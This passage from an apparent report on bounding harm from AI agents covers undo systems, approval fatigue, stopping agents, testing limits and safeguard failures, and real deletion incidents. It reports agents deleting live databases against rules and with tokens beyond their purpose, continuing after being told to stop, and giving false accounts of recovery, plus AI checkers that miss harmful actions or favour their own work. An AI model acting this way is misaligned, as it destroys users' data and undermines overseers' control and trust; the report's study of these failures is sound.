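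If nobody can undo an action, the deployer can plan how to compensate for it. A company can refund a wrong charge, correct a false statement or replace a leaked password. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable only if the cost is limited and known in advance, and having a refund button does not prove that. For example, a refund returns a customer's money but not the late fee they paid because the wrong charge had emptied their account.

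An agent can crash partway through compensation. If it has issued a refund but not recorded it, its replacement may issue the refund again. Jarmak proposes recording the intended action under a unique identifier before sending it. If the replacement retries with the same identifier, the payment service can return the first result instead of paying twice.

### Two undo systems compared

*L3M*, by Amazon researchers Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), and *PARALLAX*, by Fokou (2026), describe agent systems with undo built in. In Parallax, a component called Chronicle handles recovery.

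| | L3M | Parallax |
|---|---|---|
| When it saves | Before a file tool writes | Before an action it classes as destructive |
| What it restores | All files changed since a chosen turn, and the agent's code branches | The file or setting that the action affected |
| How long copies last | Until Git clears out old data | By default, up to 100 snapshots and 30 days |
| Evidence | A proof that a saved file reads back as the original | A working design, without a reported restoration test |

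L3M groups an agent's changes by turn, so a user can reverse a whole piece of work without finding every affected file. Eisenach and colleagues state that L3M's proof assumes Git's storage returns the data it received. In the formal model, an undo goes ahead only if the file still contains what the agent wrote, which would protect a colleague's later edit.

Chronicle keeps complete copies outside the agent's reach, and the user starts the rollback. Restoring a complete copy could erase later edits, as in Waghmare and Sufi's experiment. Chronicle's limit of 100 snapshots may also be too low for a fast agent. If it discards the oldest copies first, an agent that overwrites 500 files in one run would leave the user with only the last 100 copies. Fokou's tests measured how many harmful actions Parallax blocked, not how reliably Chronicle restores files.

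L3M and Parallax can both miss changes that an agent makes indirectly. L3M saves files when its own file tools change them, but it cannot undo commands that have already run. Parallax must classify an action as destructive before it saves anything, and it does not inspect the contents of scripts that the agent runs. YoloFS avoids this weakness because it holds back every file change, whichever command caused it, but like the other two, it cannot recall a sent email.

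### Using reversibility to decide what needs a person

If software can reliably undo an action, a person can review it afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore requires approval only for actions in class R2 or above. L3M's looser rule lets an agent act without review if the action is reversible *or* if a person has limited its reach in advance. For instance, an agent may send code to a repository named in its permissions, even though nobody can undo the transfer.

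L3M's rule saves attention, but as Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge, limiting the destination does not limit the harm if the data is sensitive. Reversibility also differs from severity. An email with a typo is irreversible but harmless, while a deleted customer database may be fully restorable and still shut a company down for a day. A reasonable rule would require approval when an effect is both hard to reverse and large enough to matter, with size judged against the harm threshold.

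When L3M requires a review, a second model examines the action first. The two models can exchange arguments or find a safer way to do the job, and a person decides only if they still disagree. In tests on 37 programming tasks, they still disagreed in 2.4% of reviewed calls. The reviews added about 85% more model calls and did not measurably change the success rate. When Eisenach and colleagues removed the tools that need review, the share of tasks solved within three attempts fell from 41.7% to 27.0%.

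Waghmare and Sufi estimated the burden on people by replaying 2,158 recorded agent runs and counting the calls at which their software would have asked for approval. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A simpler rule that required approval for every change would have produced 1,895 requests, so the classes did not reduce interruptions.

The extra requests did catch more attacks. In 29 runs, Waghmare and Sufi could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their software would have requested approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 under the simpler rule. All 11 additional cases came from treating a web page visit as a possible leak. A rule that required approval only for severe actions produced 1,087 requests in the harmless runs but would have caught just nine of the 29 attacks.

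The replay used one older model, and no real person reviewed the approval requests, so it does not show how much harm the requests would prevent. It does suggest that labelling actions saves little work if few of them are restorable. Adding simulated backups removed only one approval request from the harmless runs, because few actions in those runs were private file edits that a backup could cover.

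At 1.6 approval requests per run, a company whose agents complete 20,000 tasks a day would face about 32,000 requests. If each took 30 seconds to check properly, the company would need about 33 people working eight-hour days. Most companies would probably let people approve requests faster than that.

### Whether people check what they approve

People who approve many requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure does not prove that anyone approves without looking. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

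Anthropic's automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. People refused only six commands that the check had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Even so, a person who misses most clearly dangerous commands provides weak protection.

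In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found better but still poor results among 113 people without a software background, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of those seven, but 35% of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had requested.

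The two experiments may have had different results because they differed in how often a request should have been refused. In Yan's study, more than a third of the requests should have been, and each request described its effect in plain language. Anthropic's experiment had one dangerous command among many routine ones. Real work is probably closer to Anthropic's experiment, because most requests from a competent agent are harmless.

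Yan also let some participants write rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. Writing the rules may have made them feel that the remaining requests were safe, but Yan did not test this. Yan assigned some people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

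Poorly designed approval requests make careful checking harder. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products show the raw command on a single line. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits anything that file contains. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They found that how closely people check depends on time pressure and trust in the agent, and they advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference.

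### How much protection approval gives

When calculating an agent's maximum completed effect, a reviewer should include what would happen if someone approved the worst request the agent could make. A reviewer who stops counting at the approval request is assuming that the person will catch the error. The Safe System approach does not rely on drivers to catch their errors, and the experiments give little reason to rely on people approving requests to do so.

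If an agent proposes one ruinous payment a year and people catch 60% of such requests, as in Yan's study, the company can expect the loss about once every two and a half years. At Anthropic's 13.6% catch rate, the loss would happen nearly every year. Approval makes the loss less frequent but doesn't reduce its size, so an enforced cap still has to keep it below the harm threshold.

Approval can still be useful for decisions below the threshold, particularly those that depend on what the user wants. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some rejections surely concern taste and not safety, but they suggest that people do engage with a plan. Approving a plan also takes one decision instead of dozens. However, the agent may later depart from the plan, so software still has to check the individual actions.

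Reducing the number of approval requests helps only if the important ones remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated people who become more likely to approve with each request. When the software asked only about payment amounts and new payees, 31% of simulated sessions still ended in a successful attack, mostly through actions that no longer needed approval. Attackers could also split one large payment into many small ones, which always worked unless the software limited the total. The limit stopped every such attack. The exact percentages depend on an assumption about how quickly people tire, so they matter less than the routes the attacks took.

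For the few effects that need a person's approval, OpenAI recommends showing the approver the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. The system must also treat silence as a refusal. By default, Parallax refuses a request after five minutes without a response, and it limits the number of requests so that an attacker cannot wear the user down. Jarmak adds that a refusal must prevent the action, because some review systems record a rejection but let the work continue.

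Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is compatible with its experiment if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has time and knows the system. The testers who missed dangerous commands were working through a stream of routine requests, so their results may not apply to an engineer who reviews one database change a week. None of these studies measured that kind of review.

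### Stopping an agent

Recovery cannot properly begin until the agent stops causing damage, and telling it to stop may not work. Yan cites a safety researcher whose agent began deleting emails from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. The deployer therefore needs controls outside the model, one to end the task and another to revoke the agent's credentials.

Ending the refund agent's task after ten minutes, in the earlier example, would limit the loss to $300,000 if all payments stopped with it. But suppose the agent has already passed a list of refunds to another service, with a token that remains valid for 20 more minutes. If that service keeps paying at the same rate, the loss reaches $900,000. The time *t* in the blast radius formula therefore runs until the last payment goes out, which may be well after the agent has stopped.

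Restarting an agent creates another risk. A controller may lose contact with an agent, assume it has failed and start a replacement while the first agent is still working. Jarmak describes a safeguard that gives each replacement a higher number. The system the agents act on refuses any change carrying an old number, so the first agent can do no more damage there even if nobody can reach it.

Detection is usually the largest part of *t*, and the agent is a poor source of warnings. Zhong and colleagues found that, in the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed later and 8% never did. A monitor should therefore measure effects directly, such as refunds per minute, rather than rely on the agent's reports.

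On roads, the corresponding stage is post-crash care, which includes the emergency call, the ambulance and hospital treatment. Fast treatment can keep an injury from becoming fatal or permanent. Delay also increases *u* for an agent's error, because backups expire and customers spend money they received by mistake. Unlike a collision, which is over before the ambulance sets out, an agent's error can continue until someone intervenes, so a fast response can prevent harm as well as treat it.

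OpenAI divides the response to an error into four stages. Responders stop the work, contain the problem by removing the narrowest capability that caused it, recover by repairing what changed, and learn by improving the limits or tests. They also need to find out whether data left the organisation, because restoring a database does not undo a leak. OpenAI would let software take containment steps that people have approved in advance, but leave serious or unclear cases to human responders. Stopping an agent can also cause problems, since one interrupted halfway through moving customer records may leave some in both places and others in neither.

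OpenAI says a deployer should practise the response before giving an agent broad autonomy, with drills that include an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The deployer should also write down who responds and what conditions must be met before the agent resumes. Drills let the deployer measure *t* instead of guessing it. If the refund shop has assumed 10 minutes but needs 40, its possible loss is $1.2 million instead of $300,000, and it has to lower the agent's limits until the response gets faster.

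## Checking that the limits hold when the model is wrong

An agent that has finished thousands of tasks without an accident may never have tested the limits placed on it, because a limit does nothing until the agent attempts something harmful. Its good record is mainly evidence about the model rather than the limits.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent trials without a serious error. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that the record cannot rule out at 95% confidence. For large *n*, it is close to

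*p* = 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 trials without a serious error. At that rate, a company whose agents take 300,000 actions a day would have about 90 serious errors a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million, it would need about three million such trials.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw in a drug trial. When a study reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how hard the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Reports on AI models often don't answer such questions. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one result from OpenAI came from repeated attempts at a single task, while one from Anthropic counted tasks on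 which the model had 30 tries each. The rule of three doesn't apply directly to either result, because it requires independent trials that resemble real use.

An average success rate can also hide damage. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, has a category called "dangerous success" for runs in which the new service works but the agent has broken an existing one. An ordinary success rate would count these runs as successes. The benchmark's standard for real use is a damage rate of about one in 100,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 300,000 runs without damage.

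How many attempts a clean record covers also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent failed all ten test attempts at each step. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. The record supports this for up to 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

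Some failures will be of a kind nobody has seen before. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating an upper limit on the chance that the next session produces a new kind of failure. A developer can check this limit after every session and stop testing once it is low enough. An ordinary confidence limit would be unreliable here, because someone who keeps checking may stop on a lucky result. The method doesn't measure how bad a new kind of failure could be, which a deployer with a harm threshold also needs to know.

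### Starting from the wrong action

The alternative is to test the limits without running the model. The tester assumes that the model has already chosen a harmful action, sends that action to the software that should stop it, and measures how much harm gets through.

Fokou uses "Assume-Compromise Evaluation" to mean testing safeguards as if the model were already compromised, and shows why this is needed. When Parallax was attacked with real models in place, all three models refused to propose the harmful actions, so the attacks failed whether its safeguards were on or off. The test therefore couldn't show whether the safeguards worked. Muruaga's tests of Bounded Agents avoided this problem by also assuming a compromised model.

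The steps below are one way to test the refund agent described earlier, which has a cap of $2,000 a day. They combine the sources' advice, but the sequence is original to this report.

1. Choose the worst action the agent's permissions allow. Here it is a stream of $500 refunds, 60 a minute.
2. Insert it in a realistic copy of the system, with the same settings and the same kind of credential, but with a payment service that moves no money.
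3. Record which limit stopped it and how much got through. The cap should refuse the fifth refund.
4. Restore the earlier state, and check that everyone else's later work is still there.
5. Time the response, from the first harmful refund until the last one stops.

The third step needs the most care. If a rate limit blocks the refunds before they reach $2,000, the cap is still untested, so the tester should switch off the rate limit and try again. OpenAI says that operators should know which boundary blocked a task, and that logs should distinguish blocked attempts from harmful effects that occurred.

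A test can also pass because it is broken. If the tester mistypes the account number, every refund will fail and the cap will appear to work. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) therefore counts a scenario as valid only if the attack can reach its target and the test can detect its success. The tester can check this by running the scenario once with the limits off and confirming that the harm occurs in the copy. A system that refuses everything would also pass every safety test, so the tester should try some ordinary refunds too.

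To test recovery, Jarmak recommends killing the agent at chosen moments, including between sending a payment and recording it, and checking whether its replacement sends the payment again. Staff response times are more realistic when drills are unannounced, and they may be very different at 3 a.m. on a Sunday than on a Tuesday morning.

A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request, so varied requests test it better than thousands of repetitions. For the cap, that means trying refunds on both sides of midnight, from several sessions at once, and through any other route to the payment system. Rules that must recognise harmful actions are harder to test. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 rules that look for dangerous patterns in an agent's proposed actions. The rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in two collections that their developers had used to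 tune or patch them, but 52.9% in a third collection, which covered cloud systems and other areas the rules did not target. A spending cap avoids this weakness because it only has to add up the payments.

### Fault injection and road ratings

Software engineers have long tested systems by breaking them on purpose, a method called *fault injection*. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. In chaos engineering, which *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces to Netflix's Simian Army tools, engineers inject failures into live systems to see whether the service keeps running.

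ReliabilityBench applies this method to agents by making their tools fail and checking whether the agents can handle the failures. A test of deployment limits instead treats the agent as the faulty part and checks whether the limits around it hold. The test should normally run in a copy of the deployment, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

Road engineers can judge how safe a design is without staging a crash. iRAP records more than 50 features of a road that affect risk and rates the safety built into it from one to five stars. The ratings do not require detailed crash data, so an authority can find a dangerous stretch before anyone dies there. According to iRAP's *What is Star Rating?*, each extra star roughly halves the cost of deaths and serious injuries. Studies in several European countries generally found fewer or less costly crashes on roads with higher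 ratings, though the strength of the link varied.

A reviewer could score an agent deployment in a similar way, checking whether its caps are enforced, its credentials expire and its backups are out of the agent's reach. This would find missing limits with little work, before anyone builds a test copy. But the weights in the score would be guesses until there were enough incidents to check them against, as researchers can check road ratings against crash records. Each kind of harm should also have its own score, because strong protection against lost money doesn't prevent leaked records. For a similar reason, iRAP rates roads separately for car occupants, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians.

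### When two safeguards fail together

Deployers often combine safeguards so that one catches what another misses. If two safeguards each miss 1 error in 100, and their failures are independent, they both miss only 1 in 10,000. But a single cause may make both fail, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

The usual way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, define *β* as the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a common cause. If each of two similar safeguards fails with probability *q*, the chance that both fail is approximately

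*P* = [(1 − *β*)*q*]² + *βq*

The first term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and the second covers shared failures. With *q* = 0.01 and *β* = 0.1, the terms are 0.000081 and 0.001, which add up to about 1 in 900. More than 90% of the remaining risk comes from shared failures.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Errors that both safeguards miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
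| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 900 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

Rausand and Lundteigen report that a checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives *β* values of 1 to 10% for sensors and for the devices that act on their signals. At *β* = 0.1, adding a third similar safeguard lowers the chance that they all fail only slightly, from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,000, because the *β*-factor model assumes that a common cause defeats every safeguard in the group. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes in a handbook that this assumption ignores causes that defeat only some of the safeguards, but finds the model useful when data are scarce.

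Safeguards that look different can still share a weak part. The Sequoyah nuclear plant had some feedwater pumps driven by electric motors and others by turbines, but the NRC reports that in 1998 the packing failed on both kinds. Similarly, one stolen administrator password might let an attacker switch off both a spending cap and a network filter. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on protection at the Large Hadron Collider, recommends safeguards that measure different things and use different technologies or power sources. For the shop, a cap in the payment service and a model that reads the reason for each refund would have little in common.

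### A model that checks its own work

If the same model serves as both agent and checker, whatever misled the agent may also mislead the checker. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) also found, across ten models, that a model tended to rate an action as safer when the action appeared earlier in the conversation as its own work than when it saw the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, this made the model five times as likely to approve a code patch influenced by a prompt injection.

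Khullar and colleagues found that a model's bias toward its own work was strongest when it judged actions it had just generated. A deployer who tests the checker only on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how reliable it is. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself, so starting a new conversation for each check should remove much of the bias, but not blind spots that come from the model's training.

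*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) found that four small open models could barely tell their own wrong steps from right ones in maths problems. When they made their first mistake, their stated confidence still averaged at least 95%. Larger models may do better.

Yang measured how often safeguards miss the same harmful actions, using 560 examples.

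| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one AI checker | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI checkers | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two AI checkers were different Claude models. The beta-factor formula gives their results a *β* of about 0.46, far above the range for industrial sensors. Some of the overlap in their misses is probably because certain actions are hard for any model to judge, and Yang could not separate this from a shared flaw. Whatever the reason, the pair lets through almost five times as many errors as multiplying their miss rates would predict. The rules and the checker together missed close to the number of errors that independence would predict, but the data were too few to prove independence, and no attacker was adapting to the safeguards.

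Buying the checker from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make similar errors more often, but so do accurate models in general. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. In Yang's tests, pairs of models from different companies had no clear advantage once the records reliably showed which model had answered.

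A second model can still be useful. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had various coding agents write 48 programs to the same specification and ran them on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Yet taking the majority answer from groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, a large reduction, though smaller than independent failures would give.

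Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors inserted from an independent source, to measure how much the checker's misses depend on the source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If a checker misses 2% of inserted errors but 10% of the agent's own, the ratio is 5, and a test that used only inserted errors would understate its miss rate on the agent's errors by a factor of five. The deployer therefore needs both kinds of error to test an AI checker, but either kind can test a spending cap, which applies the same limit regardless of the error's source.

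### Widening access and testing again

OpenAI wants the deployer, before giving an agent more access, to write down how the agent could credibly fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which actions need approval. It also wants monitoring and recovery to cover the new access. Jarmak would widen an agent's authority one step at a time within one class of action. Evidence from one class would not count toward another, so tests of refunds would not justify letting the agent cancel orders. Some actions would always need approval, however good the agent's record.

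Suppose the shop wants to raise its cap from $2,000 to $20,000 a day after 3,000 correct refunds. By the rule of three, that record is still consistent with a serious error rate as high as one in 1,000. The shop should rerun the inserted error at the new cap, including a run across midnight, when the daily cap resets and the loss could reach $40,000. It should then compare the loss with its harm threshold. If the loss is too large or the cap fails, the shop should keep the old limit. Otherwise, it can grant the wider access for a fixed period, since OpenAI prefers time-limited grants to permanent ones.

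OpenAI also calls for a new review when an agent gets new tools, data or autonomy, or runs somewhere new. A change of model matters too, especially for an AI checker, because an upgrade can weaken the safeguard even if the new model is better at most other work. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 17.0% of harmful actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 6.8% in one round and 3.8% in another.

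The deployer may not know that the model has changed. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus and got answers from another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field naming the model that had answered. Deployers should record that field for every call and test again if it shows an unexpected version.

Earlier tests of a fixed limit remain valid when the agent's model changes, because those tests never relied on the model. If the payment system hasn't changed, the cap will still block the fifth refund. But a more capable model may find a way to cause harm that nobody listed, so the deployer should search again for the worst the agent can do and test the limits against anything new.

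## What agent failures so far show

Several people have accidentally run the last section's test on live data. In each case, an agent took a harmful action, and its users found out which limits were in place. The most reliable accounts come from the people who lost the data and the companies that hosted it, because later retellings often get details wrong.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it came across a credential that didn't match. The founder, Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data, using a Railway token it had found in an unrelated file.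 Its single request deleted the live database and the backups stored in the same volume within nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes. Written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but it sent the deletion request anyway. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The model composed this explanation afterward, so it is weak evidence of what caused the action.

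Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent used a Railway token with access to the whole account. Smith (2026), in the later *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says instead that it used an Amazon cloud key, which neither Crane nor Railway mentions.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Railway says customers could already restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, but the setup process made the broadest kind the easiest to create. Those restrictions might not have helped, because a token that manages a live service's domains needs access to the live environment. PocketOS needed a token that could change domains but not delete data.

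At first PocketOS had only a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records and emails. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that Railway also kept off-site copies for disasters and that PocketOS had its data back two days later. Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete, so PocketOS seems to have permanently lost little or no data. Restoring the data could not undo the weekend of disruption for its customers.

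Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, and the same delay would have prevented most of this. But the agent used the programming interface, where deletions took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there and now also delays the deletion of backups.

The delay covers only the deletion of whole volumes. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased tables with a command inside the database asked for the same help PocketOS had received. A reply said the situation was very different because Railway's safeguards deal with events in its own infrastructure. A deployer who relies on the delay therefore still needs a backup to recover from destructive commands run inside the database.

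### Three other deletions

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose service writes and hosts software. Lemkin posted on X that he had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced in response that the service would automatically separate development databases from live ones. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data, so recovery instructions should come from the system that holds the backups.

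A year later, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website, with permission to run commands and repair the database's structure. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reconstructs the case from the developer's Reddit post. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a disposable "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the address of the live database instead.

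The command reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the old files used for the rebuild didn't include them. The agent reported the damage itself, unlike most agents in the reports Zhong and colleagues studied. Backups and other sources preserved most of the data, but the developer had to rebuild the site and fill in the missing data.

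A person approving commands could easily have missed this one, because "migrate diff" sounds like a harmless comparison and only one of the addresses that followed made it dangerous. Database permissions would have been a better safeguard, because an account without the right to drop tables can't drop them, whatever the command is called.

The largest deletion by number of files has the weakest evidence. In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer later removed the post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that nobody has independently verified the account.

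According to Cross, the developer had told the agent to change only a test copy and leave the original alone. The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* traces the loss to the agent's own clean-up script, which did not correctly recognise some Windows links. Emptying such a link can empty the folder it points to. The local Git history was also lost. The agent deleted about 470 files a second, so nobody could have stopped it in time to save much.

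For each case, the table lists one limit that would have kept the loss small. The limits are this report's own analysis, based on these accounts.

| Case | Limit that would have bounded the loss | What the agent could still have damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | A separate database for development | The development data |
| PocketOS | Delayed deletion by every route | Records inside the database |
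| Opus 5 website | A database account that cannot drop tables | Any rows it was allowed to edit |
| 48,218 files | Write access to the copy only, checked after following links | The copy |

A reviewer could have found the missing limits before these accidents without predicting the particular mistakes. Although nobody was likely to foresee that an agent would use a live database as a shadow database, a reviewer could have asked whether its account could drop tables. Similarly, a review of the PocketOS token's permissions would have shown that it could delete volumes.

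### The television series that no agent deleted

In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a reality series a month before its premiere on TV4. According to a summary of the report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the series, and hundreds of days of work were lost. TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

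Five days later TV4 rejected the story. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), TV4's investigation found that a person had deleted the series by mistake and that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers are editing the series again for release in 2027. TV4 investigated its own programme, so its finding is not independent, but the only evidence against it comes from anonymous sources.

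This case therefore doesn't belong on a list of agent failures, although that week's headlines presented it as one. It still supports designing limits around the possible damage, because a tested backup would have saved the edit whether a person or an agent had deleted it.

### When a limit held

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude on 4 November 2026 to renumber the pages in some old lecture notes. He came back from lunch to find it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. He recovered everything from Dropbox's version history, which Cross points out Claude could not reach.

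A similar feature, the 30-day retention of deleted files in Apple's iCloud, saved the family photos of the investor Nick Davidov. According to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*, he had let Claude Cowork remove temporary Office files, and it also deleted a folder of photos, using terminal commands that bypass the Trash. Davidov had no separate backup, and iCloud had already synchronised the deletion, so the photos were missing there too. He could still restore tens of thousands of them from iCloud's deleted files.

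The same kind of protection works when no AI is involved. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the systems of a large Australian investment fund. Google's copies in other regions did not prevent the loss, but a backup at another company kept the fund from losing everything it had stored with Google (The Pragmatic Engineer, *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*, 2024).

Baude and Davidov were partly lucky, since nothing suggests that either chose his storage service with an agent's mistakes in mind. Davidov also had to notice the loss within 30 days.

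Cases where a limit blocked the harmful action altogether are harder to find. When a payment system refuses an agent's fifth refund, the company has no loss to report and journalists have no story. Public accounts of successful limits are therefore mostly about recovery, and probably understate how often permissions and caps work.

Tests of safeguards can also destroy files if they run on real data. Tom's Hardware reports one such case in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

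### Cyera's 188 cases

Cyera, a company that sells data security products, has published a much larger collection, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). The researchers started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, research, the security press and online forums. They had Claude Opus 4.7 clean and sort the reports using a series of prompts, then reviewed the results by hand. They kept 344 cases relevant to companies, 188 of which involved no outside attacker.

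The largest category is damage in the real world, with 137 cases.

| Kind of damage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Disrupted services or physical operations | 30 |
| Hidden errors, such as invented records | 23 |
| Lost money | 19 |

Another 59 cases involve weak access controls or agents that bypassed them, and 22 involve exposed data. The three categories add up to 218, not 188. Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference, though some cases may appear in more than one category.

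Several entries should be treated with caution. The collection describes some PocketOS data as permanently lost, although Railway had already announced a full recovery. It lists three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill, so it may have counted one story more than once. It also includes a serious leak of customer records that Sears exposed through an open database behind a chatbot, but the leak did not require any error by the chatbot.

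Cyera has a commercial reason to count broadly, because its customers buy protection against these failures, but many of the cases link to reports by the people affected. Halamish and Tokarev believe that companies hide most leaks and access problems, which would make the true number higher. They don't say how often they overruled the model during manual review, so readers can't tell how accurate the sorting is.

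The collection is more useful for identifying the kinds of harm a review should cover. One coding agent spent $4,200 in three hours by repeating a failed request. At that rate, an enforced cap of $100 would have stopped it in just over four minutes. Hidden errors are harder to limit. If an agent fills a database with invented records that look real, the owner may not notice until the last clean backup has expired. A deployer concerned about this needs to check the data regularly against an outside source, such as bank statements, and keep backups for longer.

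### What a list of incidents cannot show

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 public cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents. But more use could produce more incidents even if each agent became safer. If agents caused 10 incidents in 100,000 tasks one year and 100 incidents in two million tasks the next, the number of incidents would grow tenfold while the rate per task halved. Cyera has no count of tasks completed without incident, so its figures fit either a rising or a falling rate.

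The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) also doesn't show how often agents overstep. It reports that 53% of organisations had agents exceed their scope, but a company where this happened once in a million tasks would count the same as one where it happened every day. Claw Times reports that the industry group collected 445 responses from IT and security staff in September and November 2025, and that Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey and helped write the questions.

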